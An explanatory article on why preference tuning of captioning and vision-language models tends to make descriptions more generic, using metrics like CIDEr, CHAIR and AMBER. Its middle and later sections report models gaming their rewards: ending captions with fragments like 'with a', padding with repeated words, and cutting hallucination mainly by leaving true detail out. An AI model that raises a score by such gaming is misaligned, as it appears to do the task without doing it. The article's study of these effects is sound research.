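# Why preference tuning of captioning and vision-language models can make descriptions more generic and less informative

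## What is preference tuning, and what makes a description generic?

A vision-language model takes an image and some text as input and writes text. When a user asks what is in a photograph, the model writes a caption, which may be one sentence or several paragraphs long. Preference tuning is a late stage of training that pushes the model towards outputs that a person, another model or an automatic metric scores as better. Developers apply it to captions mainly to get rid of false statements, and it usually reduces them. Many tuned models also name fewer objects, give less exact detail or write much the same caption every time. Captions with any of these problems are usually called "generic".

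### How a model writes a caption

A model writes a caption one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the prompt and the tokens so far. A decoding rule then picks one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. The model adds the token to the text and repeats the step until the rule picks the end-of-sequence (EOS) token. Because the model predicts EOS the same way as any other token, training can make captions end earlier or later.

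The log-probability of a whole caption is the sum over its tokens. In the notation of Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, with x for the image and prompt, y for the caption and π for the model:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Preference tuning works on this quantity, raising it for some captions and lowering it for others.

Nothing in the procedure checks a word against the image. The image and the preceding words both influence the next token, and sometimes the preceding words have more influence. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an older captioning model that wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture without a fork. A model given only the image predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while a model given only the preceding words ranked "fork"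 first.

The fork is a hallucination, which is a claim that the image does not support. A claim is one checkable statement about, for example, an object, a colour or a count. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of hallucination: objects that are not in the image, wrong attributes (colour, number, size or state), and wrong relations between objects. Most research focuses on absent objects, but other errors are also common. When human annotators corrected model responses to about 1,400 prompts for RLHF-V, 41.2% of the corrections concerned objects, 20.3% positions, 16.5% numbers and 10.0% attributes. The rest concerned actions and miscellaneous errors.

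Developers have practical reasons to tune against hallucination. Yu and colleagues point to autonomous driving and to systems that guide visually impaired people. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) add in *AMBER* that hallucinated content tends to sound plausible, which makes it most dangerous to users who lack the knowledge to doubt it. People also seem to dislike false claims more than vague ones. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a captioning challenge whose human judges put correctness above specificity, but they also cite a study of visually impaired users in which some wanted correctness and others wanted coverage. A developer who trades detail for accuracy is therefore serving a preference that only some people hold.

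### Two families of preference tuning

Preference tuning starts from a model that can already describe images, having learned from large collections of images and text and then usually from demonstrations of good answers. Here, "base model" means the model just before the preference tuning under study. Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, calls preference optimisation the standard way to reduce object hallucination. It is also used outside hallucination research. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), post-training for that family of open models ends with reinforcement learning, which is partly meant to align the models with human preferences.

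**Fixed-pair methods** use training data that the developer collects beforehand. For each image and prompt, the data set holds one chosen and one rejected answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known method, DPO, in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Its loss falls as the model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one more strongly than the base model does. DPO needs no separate reward model, and the model need not generate new answers during training. *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)* (2025) describes DPO as the dominant framework for reducing hallucination in vision-language models.

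The pairs are made in different ways. For RLHF-V, the rejected answer was the model's own text, and the chosen answer was the same text after a person corrected the wrong segments. Among the methods Lee compares, RLAIF-V uses feedback from other AI models, HA-DPO uses rejected answers with inserted hallucinations, and CHAIR-DPO uses an automatic hallucination metric.

In preference tuning with **sampled answers**, the model writes new answers throughout training, a scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The scorer is often a reward model, a network trained to predict human judgments. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023) presents the first large multimodal model trained this way. Annotators picked the more hallucinated of two responses, and reinforcement learning then trained the model to maximise a reward that simulated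 their judgments.

Much recent work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from a paper on mathematical reasoning, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model samples a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer i receives an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four captions of one photograph receive rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.22. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of roughly +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes the two captions above the mean more probable and the other two less probable. In the standard version, every token of a caption gets that caption's advantage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with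 others for the same prompt. A caption with little detail can therefore get a positive advantage simply because the rest of its group scored worse.

*Beyond Saying Less* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies training methods for vision-language models, with DPO and its variants as off-policy and GRPO and its variants as on-policy. On-policy training is attractive because it works on the mistakes the model makes now, while a fixed data set may contain mistakes that the model no longer makes or never made.

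### The objective they share

Different as they look, the two families aim at the same target. Rafailov and colleagues write it as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the expected reward, the average score of the captions y that the tuned model π_θ generates. The second term is a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, normally the base model. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the log of the ratio of each caption's probability under the tuned model to its probability under the reference model, and averages it over captions from the tuned model. β sets how strong the penalty is.

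This objective has an exact solution, and the solution is more informative than the formula above:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the ideal tuned model is the base model with its captions reweighted by reward. Suppose the base model finds two captions equally probable, but one scores 0.2 higher. With β at 0.1, the higher-scoring caption becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as the other. With β at 0.02, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the tuned model almost never produces the other caption. Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO by rearranging this solution to express a caption's reward in terms of how far its probability has moved from the base model's, so DPO can optimize the objective without computing an explicit reward.

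According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and maintains diversity by preventing collapse onto a single high-reward answer. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), also a paper on mathematics, leaves the KL penalty out of its objective, while Long and colleagues keep one for captions.

Neither the reward nor the penalty measures how many facts a description contains. If correct details don't raise the reward, only the penalty keeps the tuned model near the base model's level of detail, and how strongly it does so depends on β.

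### What "generic" can mean

An accurate caption for a photograph might read, "A border collie leaps for a red frisbee while a woman watches from a bench." This caption can become more generic in at least three ways.

A description can lose **coverage**, the share of the facts or objects in the image that it states. "A border collie leaps for a red frisbee" is as exact as before about the dog but no longer mentions the woman and the bench. Long and colleagues call this "saying less" when a model lowers its hallucination rate by making fewer valid claims instead of becoming more faithful. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, call a similar pattern "risk suppression". Their experiments concern methods that change how a model generates text without retraining it, so they are evidence about the pattern but not about preference tuning.

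A description can lose **specificity**, which is how exact each claim is. "A dog jumps for a toy while a person watches from a seat" mentions everything in the original caption but describes it much less exactly. *CapProbe* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a caption benchmark, accounts for this difference by recording both a broad category and a specific type for each region of an image. Hedging also makes a description less specific. "Possibly a collie or a spaniel" is hard to mark wrong but gives the reader little information. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains a captioning model on judgments of individual claims, counts such hedges as errors when the image is clear.

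A model can also lose **diversity**, which is how much several descriptions of the same image differ from one another. If asked for ten descriptions of the photograph, a diverse model might start one with the dog, another with the woman and another with the light on the grass. A model with low diversity would write the collie sentence ten times. That sentence may be complete and exact, so a model can have low diversity but high coverage and specificity. This measure doesn't apply under greedy decoding, because a model then gives only one caption for each image and prompt.

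Distinctiveness, a related property, is how well a reader can use a description to tell its image apart from similar images. "A dog catches a frisbee in a park" is not very distinctive because it fits thousands of photographs. A description that loses coverage or specificity often becomes less distinctive too, but not always. A caption that mentions only a collie's torn left ear covers almost nothing in the image, yet it might still be enough to pick out the right picture from a thousand.

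Length measures none of these. A caption can be long because it repeats itself or describes the mood of the scene at length. Lee compares LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, with its RLAIF-V version. The tuned model's captions are slightly longer on average (93.4 words against 89.7) but mention fewer distinct categories of object (2.2 against 3.2).

### Counting what is true and what is missing

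Suppose an image contains exactly 10 checkable facts, and each true claim in a caption states a different one. Caption A has 10 claims, 8 of which are true. Caption B has 5 claims, all true.

| | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims made | 10 | 5 |
| True claims | 8 | 5 |
| Precision | 80% | 100% |
| Hallucination rate | 20% | 0% |
| Coverage (recall) | 80% | 50% |
| F1 | 80% | 67% |

Precision is the share of claims that are true, and the hallucination rate is the share that are false. Coverage, which many papers call recall, is the number of true claims divided by the 10 facts available. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, 2PC/(P + C), which is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average is.

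Caption B contains fewer hallucinations than caption A but also less information, so it is clearly better by hallucination rate and clearly worse by F1. B would overtake A on F1 if it stated seven of the facts without error (82%), but not if it stated only six (75%). A caption with a single true claim has perfect precision, 10% coverage and an F1 of 18%. Its hallucination rate is zero, the same as that of a flawless description of all ten facts, so the rate alone cannot distinguish the two.

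A benchmark has to supply its own list of facts about each photograph. Huang and colleagues built theirs from multiple-choice questions, about 74 for each of 346 images. A language model tries to answer them from the caption alone and can reply that it is uncertain, which helps to separate the caption's omissions from its errors. Most research on preference tuning relies on two older, simpler measures that cover only objects.

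**CHAIR**, from Rohrbach and colleagues, checks captions against the 80 object categories of COCO, a large dataset of annotated photographs. CHAIRi is the share of object mentions that are false, and CHAIRs is the share of captions that contain at least one false object. When a model described a woman talking on a phone and added a bench that was not there, one of its three objects was false, so the caption scored 0.33 on CHAIRi and 1 on CHAIRs. Lower scores are better on both. Neither measures how many of the objects in an image the caption mentions, so recent studies also report object recall. Lee also computes a set-level object F1, which counts each category once per caption. CHAIR does not measure specificity, because its synonym list treats "player" and "person" as the same object.

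**AMBER**, from Wang and colleagues, uses 1,004 images for which people have listed the visible objects, including those in the background. Its version of the CHAIR score is the share of named objects that are not in the image, Cover is the share of listed objects that the description names, and Hal is the share of descriptions with at least one false object. A separate part of the benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions about objects, attributes and relations. For open-ended descriptions, Long and colleagues combine coverage and hallucination into a Caption Score. Like F1, it is a harmonic mean, in this case of Cover and one minus the hallucination rate.

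The AMBER scores can rank models differently on hallucination. In the original 2023 results, OpenAI's GPT-4V named 67.1% of the listed objects and Alibaba's Qwen-VL named 49.4%. Only 4.6% of the objects GPT-4V mentioned were false, compared with 5.5% for Qwen-VL, but 30.7% of GPT-4V's descriptions contained a false object, compared with 23.6% of Qwen-VL's. A description that mentions more objects has more chances to include a false one, and Hal counts a description as hallucinated if it contains even one.

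## Did earlier reward-trained captioners also become generic?

Captioning models had a similar problem years before DPO and GRPO. From about 2016, researchers used reinforcement learning to raise a captioner's score on an automatic metric. The tuned models gave the same caption to more images, mentioned fewer colours and varied their wording less. But the metric rewarded agreement with human captions, and training on it often increased hallucination, so these models became generic without becoming more cautious.

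### Self-critical sequence training

Captioners of that period first learned to imitate human captions. Training raised the probability of each word in a photograph's human caption, given the image and the caption's preceding words. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, point out two weaknesses of this method. The model learns to continue human text but later has to continue its own, so its mistakes accumulate. Imitation also doesn't optimise the metrics, such as CIDEr, that researchers used to judge captions.

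Self-critical sequence training (SCST) starts from an imitation-trained model and repeats four steps:

1. The model samples a caption for a photograph.
2. It writes a second caption by greedy decoding, as it would in normal use.
3. CIDEr scores both captions against the human ones.
4. Training makes the sampled caption more probable if it beat the greedy caption, and less probable if it scored lower.

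With w for the sampled caption, ŵ for the greedy one and r for the score, the gradient of the loss is approximately

$$\nabla L \approx -\big(r(w) - r(\hat{w})\big)\,\nabla \log p(w)$$

If the sampled caption scores 1.1 and the greedy one 0.9, training reinforces every word of the sample with a weight of 0.2. The greedy score serves as the baseline, as the group mean does in GRPO. Unlike the objective behind DPO, this loss has no penalty for moving away from the base model.

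Rennie and colleagues used SCST to raise a simple captioner's CIDEr score from 90.9 to 106.3 under greedy decoding, and its scores on three other metrics also rose. Their best system reached a CIDEr score of 114.7 on the official COCO test server, beating the previous record of 104.9. Their strongest models also became more accurate on photographs of objects in odd places. For a photograph of a boat against a building, the imitation-trained version produced "a blue of a building with a blue umbrella on it", while the SCST version's caption correctly included a blue boat.

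### Why agreement favours an average caption

CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches the way most people describe an image. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, represent each caption as a list of its phrases of one to four words. A phrase gets more weight if it is rare across the dataset, and a phrase that occurs in the human captions of every image gets none. For phrases of length n, the score is the average cosine similarity between the candidate c and the m human references s:

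$$\mathrm{CIDEr}_n(c,S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}$$

Here g is the list of weights, and the full score averages the results for n from 1 to 4. Vedantam and colleagues designed the metric to measure consensus. They asked annotators for descriptions that other people would also be likely to give, and they warn that the most human-like caption is often not the one people like best.

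To see how this average affects detail, suppose five people describe the same photograph. All five write "living room", and each adds a different detail, such as a rug or the sunlight. For simplicity, the shared phrase and each detail count as single terms of equal weight.

| Candidate caption | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Shared phrase only | 0.71 |
| Shared phrase and one of the five details | 0.60 |
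| Shared phrase and all five details | 0.58 |
| Shared phrase and a true detail that nobody mentioned | 0.50 |

The least informative caption scores highest. A caption that mentions the rug matches one reference perfectly but has a similarity of only 0.5 to each of the other four. CIDEr gives rare phrases extra weight, which favors adding details. In this example, adding one of the five details raises the score once a detail weighs more than about 3.9 times as much as the shared phrase, and adding all five raises it above about 1.7 times. Adding a true detail that no annotator mentioned never raises the score, however rare the detail is.

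SCST optimised CIDEr-D, a variant of CIDEr that also penalises differences in length between a caption and its references. A caption six words longer or shorter than a reference keeps only 61% of its similarity score for that reference. COCO captions average about ten words, so a model can add few details, even correct ones, before the penalty becomes large.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Compare and Reweight*, also describe the outcome as an "average" caption that is close to all the references. They ask why CIDEr training doesn't teach models to use rare words, which CIDEr weights more heavily. They speculate that training gets stuck on common words, partly because every reference counts equally. The arithmetic above suggests a simpler possibility, that common words sometimes do score higher. In one of their examples, an SCST-trained captioner wrote "A living room with a couch and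 a table" for two different rooms. People had mentioned wooden floors in one, and a Persian rug and sunlight in the other.

### Fewer colours, more repeated captions

*Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions* (Luo, Price and colleagues, 2018) directly compares imitation with reward training. Two captioners were trained on COCO by imitation for 40 epochs, then for another 20 epochs with either more imitation or SCST, using CIDEr as the SCST reward. The FC model receives the image as one summary vector, while the ATTN model can weight different regions of the image at each word. The table gives results for 5,000 validation images. The rows after the first two show scores from SPICE, a metric that compares the objects, attributes and relations in a caption with those in the human captions.

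| | FC, imitation | FC, CIDEr | ATTN, imitation | ATTN, CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct captions | 2,700 | 2,242 | 2,982 | 2,640 |
| Average length (words) | 8.99 | 9.30 | 9.01 | 9.20 |
| Colour | 9.32 | 5.77 | 11.78 | 7.24 |
| All attributes | 8.74 | 7.01 | 10.13 | 8.77 |
| Size | 2.74 | 1.70 | 3.67 | 2.39 |
| Number | 1.73 | 1.80 | 3.00 | 8.93 |
| Objects | 34.04 | 35.70 | 36.42 | 38.38 |
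| Relations | 4.81 | 5.17 | 5.52 | 6.21 |

CIDEr training cut the number of distinct captions by 17% for the FC model and 11% for the ATTN model. The imitation-trained models were already very repetitive, with fewer than 3,000 distinct captions for 5,000 images, so the reward made an existing problem worse.

The captions did not get shorter, and their object scores improved. But colour scores fell by almost 40% in both models, and size scores fell by more than a third. The captions seem to have become less specific without covering fewer objects, although SPICE measures agreement with what people wrote, not with everything in the image. The pattern fits the averaging explanation, because annotators are more likely to agree on the main objects than on which colours to mention.

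Some of the repeated captions fitted their images poorly. The CIDEr-trained ATTN model generated "a group of people standing in the rain with an umbrella" for a photograph of a child holding an umbrella decorated with birds and flowers. It generated the same caption for costumed waiters in front of a restaurant.

A captioner's diversity is measured by comparing its captions for the same image, not by how distinct its captions are across a dataset. In *Describing like Humans*, Wang and Chan (2019) generated ten captions for each of 5,000 test images. They computed the CIDEr similarity between every pair of captions for an image and converted the resulting matrix into a score from 0 for ten identical captions to 1 for ten completely different ones. The score correlated moderately with human ratings of diversity (0.62). Ten captions sampled from an imitation-trained model were nearly always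 completely different. After CIDEr training, they were almost always the same, and the model's vocabulary had shrunk drastically.

Some of the lost variety consisted of errors. Wang and Chan note that the imitation-trained model spread its probability so widely that sampling often picked wrong words, and its captions had low accuracy. Human captions are both varied and accurate, and they got closer to them by combining the CIDEr reward with the imitation loss. The reward suppressed poor words, while the imitation loss kept the probability from concentrating on a single caption.

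Rennie and colleagues report word probabilities that show how strong this concentration can be. For one COCO photograph, their attention models' top caption was "a white bird flying over a body of water" both before and after SCST. Multiplying the average probability per word across the caption's nine words gives the whole caption a probability of roughly 2% before SCST and roughly 80% after it, which leaves about 20% for all other captions.

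The evidence on distinctiveness is more mixed. Wang and colleagues compared four captioners before and after SCST. Their own metric, CIDErBtw, is the average CIDEr similarity between a caption and the human captions of five similar images, so a lower value means a more distinctive caption. They also measured how often a retrieval model, given a caption, ranked the right image first.

| Captioner | CIDErBtw before | CIDErBtw after | Right image first, before | Right image first, after |
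|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC | 83.4 | 90.1 | 15.4% | 11.4% |
| Att2in | 83.2 | 87.4 | 17.4% | 16.0% |
| UpDown | 79.5 | 86.8 | 20.1% | 18.5% |
| Transformer | 81.0 | 86.7 | 21.5% | 23.4% |

All four captioners became less distinctive by CIDErBtw, but retrieval improved for the Transformer, the strongest of them. CIDErBtw may exaggerate the loss of distinctiveness, because if a model learns to write more like COCO's annotators, its captions will probably also resemble the annotators' captions for similar images, even if they contain as much information as before.

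### Hallucination and other ways to score well

CIDEr training did not consistently reduce hallucinated objects in captions. Rohrbach and colleagues compared imitation and SCST versions of five captioners. CIDEr was higher for all five SCST versions, but the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose for three of them: from 10.8% to 12.2%, from 8.3% to 10.4%, and, for TopDown, from 8.4% to 13.6%. It stayed at 17.7% for a fourth model and fell from 15.4% to 14.4% for FC.

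They explain that CIDEr doesn't penalise a false object enough if the rest of the sentence matches the reference captions. The caption that added a bench to the woman on the phone scored 0.87, while a correct caption without the bench scored 0.54. An averaging reward can therefore favour a caption that mentions an object typical of the scene, even when the object isn't in the photograph.

Captions can be more varied without being less truthful. Rohrbach and colleagues also tested a captioner trained to write text that a second network could not distinguish from human captions, a method meant to increase diversity. It scored much lower on CIDEr than its imitation-trained counterpart (79.3 against 100.4), but fewer of its captions contained a hallucinated object (8.2% against 10.7%).

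In other cases, models raised their scores with text that no person would write. When Rennie and colleagues left the end-of-sentence (EOS) token out of the text that CIDEr scored, fragments such as "with a" and "and a" accounted for most of the gains. These phrases are common in human captions, so they earned credit even at the end of an unfinished sentence. CIDEr-D's penalties for length and repetition, added to prevent gaming, did not stop this. Treating EOS as a word fixed the problem, because a caption that broke off after "with a" then ended in a way that no reference did.

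On another dataset, the length penalty led to repetition. In *CIDEr-R*, dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2021) trained a captioner on Portuguese image descriptions from Instagram, which average 38 words, with only one reference per image. A caption 12 words too short keeps only about 14% of its CIDEr-D similarity. Their model learned to make captions longer by repeating words, as in "aérea aérea aérea" ("aerial" three times) for a view of a city. With a more flexible length penalty and a separate penalty for repetition, the model described the same photograph in two short sentences.

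### Rewarding captions that identify the image

The main remedy of the period was to reward distinctiveness directly, by testing whether a caption picked out its own photograph.

Luo and colleagues used a retrieval model that scores how well an image I and a caption c match, written s(I, c). They trained it on human captions, froze it and added a discriminability loss to the SCST reward:

$$R = \mathrm{CIDEr}(c) - \lambda\,L(c,I)$$

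$$L(c,I) = \max_{c'}\big[0.2 + s(I,c') - s(I,c)\big]_+ + \max_{I'}\big[0.2 + s(I',c) - s(I,c)\big]_+$$

The brackets turn negative values into zero. The other captions c′ and images I′ come from the same training batch of 128. The loss is zero only if the image matches its own caption better than any other caption, and the caption matches its own image better than any other image, both by at least 0.2. If two images in a batch receive the same caption, the first term is at least 0.2 for each of them, so the loss always penalizes repeated captions.

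With λ at 10, the number of distinct captions rose from 2,242 to 4,634 for FC and from 2,640 to 4,471 for ATTN. ATTN's colour score rose from 7.24 to 12.88, slightly higher than under imitation. The caption for the child with the umbrella became "a little girl holding an umbrella in the rain" even with λ at 1.

People could also use the added detail to tell images apart. Luo and colleagues showed workers a caption and two similar photographs, and counted how often at least four of five workers chose the right photograph.

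| Captions | At least 4 of 5 workers correct | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| ATTN, imitation | 59.1% | 122.0 |
| ATTN, CIDEr only | 56.0% | 126.0 |
| ATTN, CIDEr and λ = 1 | 61.7% | 127.7 |
| ATTN, CIDEr and λ = 10 | 64.6% | 114.3 |
| Human | 82.4% | – |

A small discriminability term improved both results, which suggests that training on CIDEr alone had not produced the captions with the highest CIDEr scores. A large term helped people more but made the captions less like the references and sometimes barely readable. One caption for an aeroplane at dusk began "a sunset of a sunset with a sunset". Wang and Chan also found that models repeat the distinctive words when the retrieval reward is very large.

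Wang and colleagues tried to correct the averaging by giving more weight to human captions that differed from the captions of similar images, so "bathed in sunlight" counted for more than "a living room with furniture". For the Transformer, this raised CIDEr from 125.1 to 128.1, and people using the captions picked the right one of two similar images 79.6% of the time instead of 75.2%. Reweighting the references was enough to make the captions more distinctive and more accurate, which supports the averaging explanation.

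In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) tuned a captioner called ClipCap without reference captions, using only unlabelled photographs and CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP scored each caption against the photograph it was written for (the target) and 99 random others. The reward was the log of the probability that these scores gave to the target. If a caption fits the target and nine other photographs equally well, and none of the rest, that probability is 1/10 and the reward is about −2.3. A caption that fits only the target gets a reward close to zero.

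Tuning made captions less similar to human references, but the size of the drop depended heavily on the references. For a captioner trained and tested on COCO, CIDEr fell slightly, from 108.6 to 105.4, while CLIP's accuracy at finding the target among 100 images rose from 74.2% to 84.8%. On Conceptual Captions, a dataset of alt-texts from the web, CIDEr fell from 87.2 to 55.3. Many of those alt-texts contain little information about the picture. The original captioner reproduced one of them exactly ("digital art selected for the #"), while the tuned version wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars".

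Dessì and colleagues then asked people to pick out the target from ten similar images in this dataset. People chose correctly 36.2% of the time with the original model's captions, 42.8% with the human captions and 47.6% with the tuned model's. The adjectives most typical of the tuned captions were colours, while those most typical of the original model's included "young", "trendy" and "general". On COCO, which neither model had trained on, the tuned model had a CIDEr score of 53.2, compared with 37.0 for the original. Much of the tuned model's loss on its own dataset therefore came from no longer matching that dataset's vague style.

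A retrieval reward still doesn't check whether each claim is true. One tuned caption wrongly called an avatar a bird but also mentioned its pink nose, which was enough for a person to choose the right image.

### From agreement to the absence of errors

The averaging mechanism requires a reward that compares each caption with several human ones. Most current preference tuning against hallucination, including RLHF-V and CHAIR-DPO, makes no such comparison and favours descriptions with fewer errors. Under CIDEr, a true detail that no annotator mentioned lowered the score even if the model had high confidence in it. A reliable error check would accept that detail but penalise the mention of a common object that isn't in the image. Current tuning is therefore more likely to remove details in which the model has low confidence than details people rarely mention.

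The older captions also contained much less detail that training could remove. A ten-word sentence names only a few objects under any training method, and CIDEr training mostly removed the objects' colours and sizes. Current models often write whole paragraphs, so they can drop many objects and still produce a fluent description. The early experiments can't show how many objects these models stop mentioning.

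Concentration is more likely to carry over. SCST and GRPO both reinforce captions that score above a baseline from the same model, and repeating this can shift most of the probability to a few high-scoring captions, whatever the reward measures. A KL penalty should slow this shift, as the imitation loss did in Wang and Chan's work. When the reward comes from human ratings, raters' preference for familiar text, known as typicality bias, could add to the concentration.

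Like a score based only on errors, CIDEr missed part of what makes a caption informative, because it gave no credit for correct details that the references didn't mention. In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues suggested also investigating metrics that count the important objects a caption misses. Retrieval rewards tested whether a caption could be used to pick out the right image, and some recent methods similarly check whether a reader can answer questions about the image from the caption alone.

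## How much do preference-tuned models leave out?

Lee measured how many objects four publicly available preference-tuned models leave out, and tested how much of their lower hallucination rate these omissions could explain. Three of the four name about a third fewer kinds of object than their base model. On COCO photographs, the base model can achieve more than half of their reduction in hallucination just by ending its descriptions earlier.

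### Four tuned versions of one model

The four models, RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO, HA-DPO and CSR, all start from LLaVA-1.5-7B. CSR is trained on its own ratings of its answers, adjusted with CLIP. Lee gave each model the same 500 COCO photographs and the same request for a detailed description, and used greedy decoding.

| | False mentions (CHAIRi) | False categories | Recall | F1 | Categories per caption | Words per caption |
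|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.4% | 26.4% | 80.5% | 76.9 | 3.2 | 89.7 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 7.4% | 68.4% | 78.7 | 2.2 | 93.4 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 7.3% | 65.1% | 76.5 | 2.1 | 77.6 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 11.4% | 66.0% | 75.7 | 2.2 | 75.1 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 21.5% | 76.2% | 77.3 | 2.8 | 83.5 |

The two hallucination columns differ because CHAIRi counts every mention of an object. If a caption mentions a real dog three times and a hallucinated cat once, the cat makes up 25% of the mentions but 50% of the categories. In these captions, 57% to 65% of object mentions repeat a category the caption has already named.

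Recall fell in all four tuned models, while their captions stayed between 75 and 93 words long. Multiplying the number of categories by the share that are false gives a rough estimate of what tuning removed. The base model's captions include about 2.4 real categories and 0.85 false ones per photograph, compared with about 2.0 and 0.16 for RLAIF-V. RLAIF-V therefore lost about one real category for every two false ones removed, and CSR lost about three for every four.

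F1 changes little with such an exchange. It rose by 1.8 points for RLAIF-V, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 4.0, and changed less for the other three models, whose intervals also included zero. On a second set of 500 COCO photographs, RLAIF-V gained only 0.5 points, while CSR lost 2.0, with an interval entirely below zero. A similar score on AMBER stayed the same for RLAIF-V and fell for the other three.

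Users who put correctness above coverage would still prefer any of the four tuned models to the base model. Rohrbach and colleagues also point out that captions are summaries, and people don't generally expect them to list every object. That is a weaker defence of leaving objects out here, because the prompt asked for detail and the tuned models used nearly as many words as before tuning.

A pair of captions in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues, 2025), which introduced CHAIR-DPO, illustrates how those words get used. For a photograph of a woman painting a wall, the base model's caption included two other people and a chair that weren't there. The tuned model's caption left them out and added the woman's glasses, which the base model had missed. It also left out a couch and the wall's green color, which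 the base model had mentioned and which Compagnoni and colleagues do not list as errors. It ended with a sentence about how much the woman seemed to enjoy painting.

### Making the base model stop earlier

Lee compares each tuned model with a version of the base model that has the same recall, to see how much of the improvement could come from saying less.

The comparison changes the logit of the EOS token, which is the score from which the model computes that token's probability. Adding a constant b to the EOS logit makes the model end its captions earlier without changing what it writes before that point. The test has four steps:

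1. The unmodified base model describes every photograph. At each step, Lee records the log-probability of EOS and of the best other token.
2. For a given b, Lee cuts each caption at the first step where the EOS value plus b reaches the value of the best other token.
3. Lee scores the shortened captions for recall and CHAIRi. Repeating this for many values of b produces a curve of hallucination against recall.
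4. Lee finds the b at which the base model's recall equals the tuned model's, and compares the two models' CHAIRi at that point.

Suppose EOS has a log-probability of −5 at the end of a sentence and the best other token has −0.5. With a bias of 4 the caption continues, and with a bias of 4.5 it ends. Cutting a finished caption at that point gives exactly the text that a new run with the bias would produce, because the biased model would have picked the same tokens up to there. Lee chose b on half of the photographs and compared the models on the other half, repeating this over several random splits to avoid fitting b to chance features of the photographs.

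With H for the hallucination rate, the results come down to three quantities:

$$\Delta_{\text{raw}} = H_{\text{base}} - H_{\text{tuned}} \qquad \Delta_S = H_{\text{stopped}} - H_{\text{tuned}} \qquad s = 1 - \frac{\Delta_S}{\Delta_{\text{raw}}}$$

Δ_raw is the tuned model's total improvement over the base model, Δ_S is the improvement that remains after stopping the base model early enough to match the tuned model's recall, and s is the share of Δ_raw that early stopping reproduces. RLAIF-V lowered CHAIRi from 14.39 to 3.39, a raw gain of 11.00 points. Stopping the base model early enough to match RLAIF-V's recall lowers its CHAIRi to about 7.65, which reproduces 61% of the gain and leaves 4.26 points.

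| | Raw gain, first COCO set | Gain left at equal recall | Share reproduced, first COCO set | Share, second COCO set | Share, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 11.00 | 4.26 | 61% | 58% | 20% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 10.49 | 2.39 | 77% | 61% | 64% |
| CSR | 8.90 | 1.28 | 86% | 74% | 103% |
| HA-DPO | 2.32 | −1.49 | 164% | 74% | 115% |

For RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR, early stopping reproduces 58% to 86% of the CHAIRi gain across the two COCO sets. The HA-DPO percentages are too unstable to mean much, because they come from dividing by a very small raw gain. RLAIF-V's share on AMBER is low because its Cover fell by only 1.8 points there, so the base model had to lose very little text to match it.

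Stopping early works because the base model's later statements are less reliable. Its full captions mention about 7.4 objects each, and the captions shortened to match RLAIF-V's recall mention about 4.6. Based on their error rates, about a quarter of the mentions that were cut off were false, compared with less than 8% of those that remained.

Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) had already proposed in *Less is More* that this happens because models are trained on descriptions containing details they can't make out, and so learn to keep writing past the limits of what they see. They found that when LLaVA-1.5-7B stops still depends partly on the image. When they obscured a photograph's content with noise, EOS became more probable, as if the text already covered what was visible. When they added a second photograph or hid part of the text, EOS became less probable.

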